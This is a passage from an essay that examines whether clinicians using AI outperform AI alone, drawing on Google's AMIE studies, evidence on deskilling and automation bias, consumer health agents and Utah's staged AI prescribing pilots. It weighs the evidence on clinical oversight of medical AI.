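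The argument for human contact held up better. Patients were mostly positive about their conversations with AMIE, and their attitudes to AI improved afterwards, but fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. They gave it lower ratings for trust than actors had in earlier studies, perhaps partly because actors have no private illness to disclose.

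The study had substantial limits. It took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. It excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, so it could not show whether AMIE recognises an emergency. The patients knew that a doctor was watching. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model, so the results combine two versions.

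Google announced the *Lancet* paper under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport came more quickly, but this remains an impression because the study had no comparison group of patients who had an ordinary appointment without the chat. A nationwide randomised study with the telehealth company Included Health, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, should be better able to test it.

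Corrado is an author of the 2025 *Nature* paper by Tu and colleagues but not of the later AMIE papers described here. The Boston preprint's acknowledgments list him among the many people thanked for supporting the project.

### Google's account in 2026

Hassidim and Chou (March 2026) wrote in *Google Research at The Check Up* that AI was turning "from a tool into a true collaborator for healthcare providers", and gave AMIE as the prime example. The wording is less of a departure than it seems, because Corrado had used the word "collaborator" himself three years earlier. But the collaborator's role has changed a great deal. In Corrado's X-ray example, the software marked a patch on an image that the radiologist was going to examine anyway. AMIE chooses the questions, records the answers and proposes the diagnoses before the doctor has met the patient.

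Google's commercial products are more conservative than its research. In November 2026 the head of Google Cloud announced a system that handles multi-step administrative and clinical paperwork "with human oversight" (Kurian (2026), in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*). It summarizes a patient's scattered records, flags conflicts between them and drafts requests for insurers to approve treatment. Gioino (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*, reported that the system cites a source for each finding, much as Corrado had wanted. For now it can read but not change patients' records, so a doctor or nurse still makes the updates and decisions.

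In TechRadar's *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work*, Aashima Gupta, who directs Google Cloud's health care strategy, made the forecast quoted in the title and added that AI would create "the capacity". Gupta assigned both empathy and clinical judgement to humans, but the AMIE studies found different results for the two. Physicians kept a lead in rapport once they could speak to the patient, while AMIE matched or beat them on much of the judgement, at least in simulations.

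In the Boston study and in Gemini for healthcare, a clinician is still responsible for the patient's care, as Corrado wanted. Google's researchers no longer treat this arrangement as permanent for every case. Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to show which cases AI could manage autonomously. In those cases, a person would monitor the system and could step in but would not approve each decision, though the clinician would still be responsible for the patient's care.

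## Does a clinician using AI do better than AI alone?

Corrado's view assumes that a clinician who checks a machine's answer improves it, or at least doesn't make it worse. A study he co-wrote gives some reason to doubt this for difficult diagnoses. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 20 US specialists in internal medicine and to an early, text-only version of AMIE.

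The task was to write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that might explain a patient's illness. Two doctors worked on each case, and each first wrote a list unaided. One then revised that list using search engines and standard reference works, while the other could also use AMIE. Specialists judged the lists, knowing the true diagnosis but not who had written each one.

A list of possible diagnoses counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among its first ten entries. AMIE's own lists were correct in about 59 of every 100 cases, compared with about 52 for doctors using both AMIE and search, 44 for doctors using search alone, and 34 for unaided doctors. Adding AMIE to search therefore gained doctors about seven correct lists per 100 cases, but using AMIE's own lists would have gained about seven more.

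AMIE helped the doctors more than the comparison with search suggests. With AMIE, 73 of the doctors' lists gained the right diagnosis and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 with search. These counts imply that the AMIE group started lower, listing the right diagnosis in 31 of every 100 cases before using AMIE, while the search group started at 36.

The doctors did worse than the tool they were using, even though they could see scans and tables of test results that it could not. McDuff and colleagues' interviews suggest that this was partly because they stuck to their first ideas. The study's design may have strengthened that tendency by making them write a list before they saw AMIE's. Some also found that their follow-up questions misled AMIE. Doctors rejected suggestions that looked wrong or irrelevant, as Corrado wants them to, but they must sometimes have rejected the right one.

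AMIE's lead was mostly in how often its list included the true diagnosis. It ranked that diagnosis first in only 29% of cases, compared with 25% for doctors using AMIE and 24% for doctors using search. Treating patients on AMIE's first guess would therefore have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A doctor could keep AMIE's full list in view while deciding which tests to order, and so lose none of its suggestions. That would still be augmentation, though McDuff and colleagues did not test it.

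This AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and newer models are much stronger. A more recent study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), they found that language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing possible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports their conclusion that the models could "augment—not replace—physician reasoning". But they had switched off the models' web search and reasoning, so their results probably understate what the best systems can do.

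### What written cases leave out

The best reply to McDuff and colleagues' result is that a case report exists only after someone has done much of a doctor's work. The journal's cases are puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. A patient who walks into a clinic brings no such summary, so someone has to examine her, choose the tests, find out whether she is willing to have a biopsy, and take responsibility if the decision turns out badly. McDuff and colleagues acknowledged the same limit and wrote that clinicians must keep their "ultimate authority and responsibility" for patients.

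This is a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but a weaker reason to let the clinician edit the machine's list. A doctor can examine a patient and obtain consent without being better than the machine at interpreting the findings.

Trials in real clinics give augmentation stronger support. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Topol (2026) describes a randomised trial of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who used an AI consultation tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Topol also cites a trial of more than 100,000 women having mammograms, in which radiologists with AI support found about 30% more breast cancers than those without it.

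These trials compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. They show that many patients would be better off if their clinicians used AI, which is most of what Corrado has claimed. They cannot show that clinicians using AI do better than AI alone, because neither trial included patients whom AI handled by itself. Including such patients would have been hard to justify ethically. AMIE's clinic study in Boston didn't include any either, since a physician watched every chat.

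### Automation bias and deskilling

A clinician who improves on the AI's results at first may add less after a year of using it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a machine. Deskilled clinicians do worse when the tool is unavailable, and they also find automation bias harder to resist, because a radiologist who can no longer spot tumours reliably has little basis for disagreeing with software that detects none.

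Better software may make both problems worse. A doctor who checks a system that is wrong once in 20 cases will often find an error. If the system is wrong once in 2,000 cases, she may go months without finding one, and careful checking starts to seem like a waste of time.

The doctors in McDuff and colleagues' study showed little sign of automation bias. They dropped the right diagnosis from their lists about as rarely after using AMIE as after using search, and their main fault was trusting AMIE too little. But they were using it for the first time, with no patients waiting. The study did not measure how much they trusted it and could not show how regular use would affect them.

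More direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. According to Topol, such software raised the detection of adenomas and polyps by more than 20% across 40 randomised trials.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres had AI and in 22.4% afterwards, or about six fewer patients in every 100.

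The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also doesn't show how long the drop lasted. Still, a drop this large among experienced doctors within months is worrying for a view that relies on doctors to check the AI.

If the software is always on, patients would still get the benefit that the randomised trials found, even if their doctors have lost some skill. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it gives up the part of Corrado's argument that requires clinicians to be able to tell when the tool is failing. It would fit his view better for hospitals to maintain the skill, which they could do by having doctors perform some procedures unaided and recording the results. The monitoring that Corrado proposed in 2023 tracks the software's predictions, and the Polish figures are a reason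 to track clinicians' unaided performance as well.

### Patients with no clinician to augment

Everything so far depends on the patient having a clinician. But in the pregnancy ultrasound project there is no sonographer, so a midwife sweeps the probe and software reads the images.

In their 2023 review, Corrado and Matias considered keeping an expert involved by having the midwife send the images to a sonographer elsewhere, but they judged this impractical where internet connections are slow or unreliable. They chose to have the software interpret the sweep instead. That choice is easy to defend, given that complications of pregnancy and childbirth contribute to 295,000 maternal deaths and 2.4 million newborn deaths a year.

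The tool augments the midwife by giving her information she couldn't get before, and she still decides what to do about it. But she can't check its reading of the images. She can only notice when a result doesn't fit the mother's dates or what she, the midwife, feels with her hands. That check is useful, but the radiologist in Corrado's X-ray example could do much more.

In Google's consumer research, people use AI without even a midwife involved. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a system of three language-model agents. One analyses data from wearable devices to answer questions such as whether the user's running has got faster since last month. Another uses medical records and reference material to explain, for example, whether a blood pressure of 137 over 83 is fine. The third is a health coach.

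In October 2026 *Nature* published a study of a Google health agent, probably this one. In *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Diaz (2026) reported that the agent outperformed Google's general-purpose Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish trivial gaps from dangerous ones. If gaps occurred at random, someone who asked for one summary a month would have nearly a 90% chance of getting at least one with a gap within a year. A doctor reading the summaries might catch the gaps, but a user at home has to catch them alone and may be using the agent because they don't know what to look for.

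For someone who would otherwise get no advice, a summary that is sound five times out of six may still be an improvement, depending on how much harm the unsound one does. Hardly anyone can find that out. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. There is no real equivalent, for people using AI without a clinician, of the monitoring Corrado wanted for AI in clinics.

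Corrado's idea of augmentation therefore doesn't address patients who have no doctor. His phrase about people providing "care for each other" can be read broadly enough to include a daughter who uses a health agent to look after her father, but it gives developers no guidance for doing this without a doctor. His 2022 vision of patients making decisions at home included doctors helping them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

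Utah has started to let AI make some clinical decisions without a doctor approving each one. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a single company for up to 12 months and extend the suspension at most twice. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first such agreement on prescribing, with a company called Doctronic (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

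Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the system checks the details against a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent test results. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

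A second company, Legion Health, has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs. In October 2026, a pilot by a third company, Nolla Health, went further by letting AI issue new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Nolla's system can choose only topical treatments, such as creams, from an approved list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

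In all three pilots the review loosens in stages.

| Pilot | What the AI may prescribe | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Legion Health | Renewals of non-controlled psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 cases | Samples, plus audits after incidents |
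| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for topical acne treatments | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% of prescriptions a month |

The companies must meet set requirements before their systems can advance to the next stage. Legion's system must agree with its reviewers in more than 98% of cases to leave the first stage and must reach 99% to leave the second, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported. Nolla's needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state has also tightened a rule in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) that let Doctronic's whole system advance after 250 patients, even if reviewers had barely seen one type of drug.

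Every prescription has a licensed physician's name on it, and the policy office counts it as physician-approved if the system followed a protocol that physicians had set. But from the second stage on, no doctor looks at the case before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, so from then on the system is autonomous medical AI by the definition used for the X-ray example.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair defence of the first stage, but the pilot is meant to reach later stages where that review stops.

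Early results were reassuring but limited. About three months in, according to the policy office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and disagreements between the system and clinicians carried a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later stages. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

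Corrado has not commented publicly on Utah, so whether its approach would satisfy him can only be inferred from what he said in 2023. That year he asked for a "speedometer and braking system", and he and Matias wrote of a "mantra of measurement". Utah has both a way to measure and a way to stop, at least in form. The companies report monthly, the state can end a pilot at any time, and a severe adverse event returns a care pathway pilot such as Nolla's to full physician review. Corrado and Matias also wrote that in cancer screening, the longer useful tools are delayed, the fewer people benefit. Doctronic makes a similar case for Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

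Even if none of Nolla's first 600 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. It rises if automation bias leads reviewers to approve prescriptions without proper scrutiny, and it falls when the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong, as must have happened often in McDuff and colleagues' cases.

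The AI's performance also becomes harder to measure as it gets more freedom. Suppose Nolla's system eventually issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, and one of them was for a rash that wasn't acne. A 10% sample would have a one in ten chance of including it. A physician would also review any case with a reported side effect, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report anything.

The state's safeguards don't cover everything either. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's policy office says that its pilots don't change the FDA's authority, but that doesn't settle whether the system needs FDA review.

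For acne creams, staged review probably comes close enough to what Corrado asked for, since mistakes are usually mild and patients can message a physician at no extra cost. It would fall well short for a drug whose harms are serious or slow to appear, because a high rate of agreement over a few hundred supervised cases would give the state very little evidence that the doctor could safely stop reviewing prescriptions.
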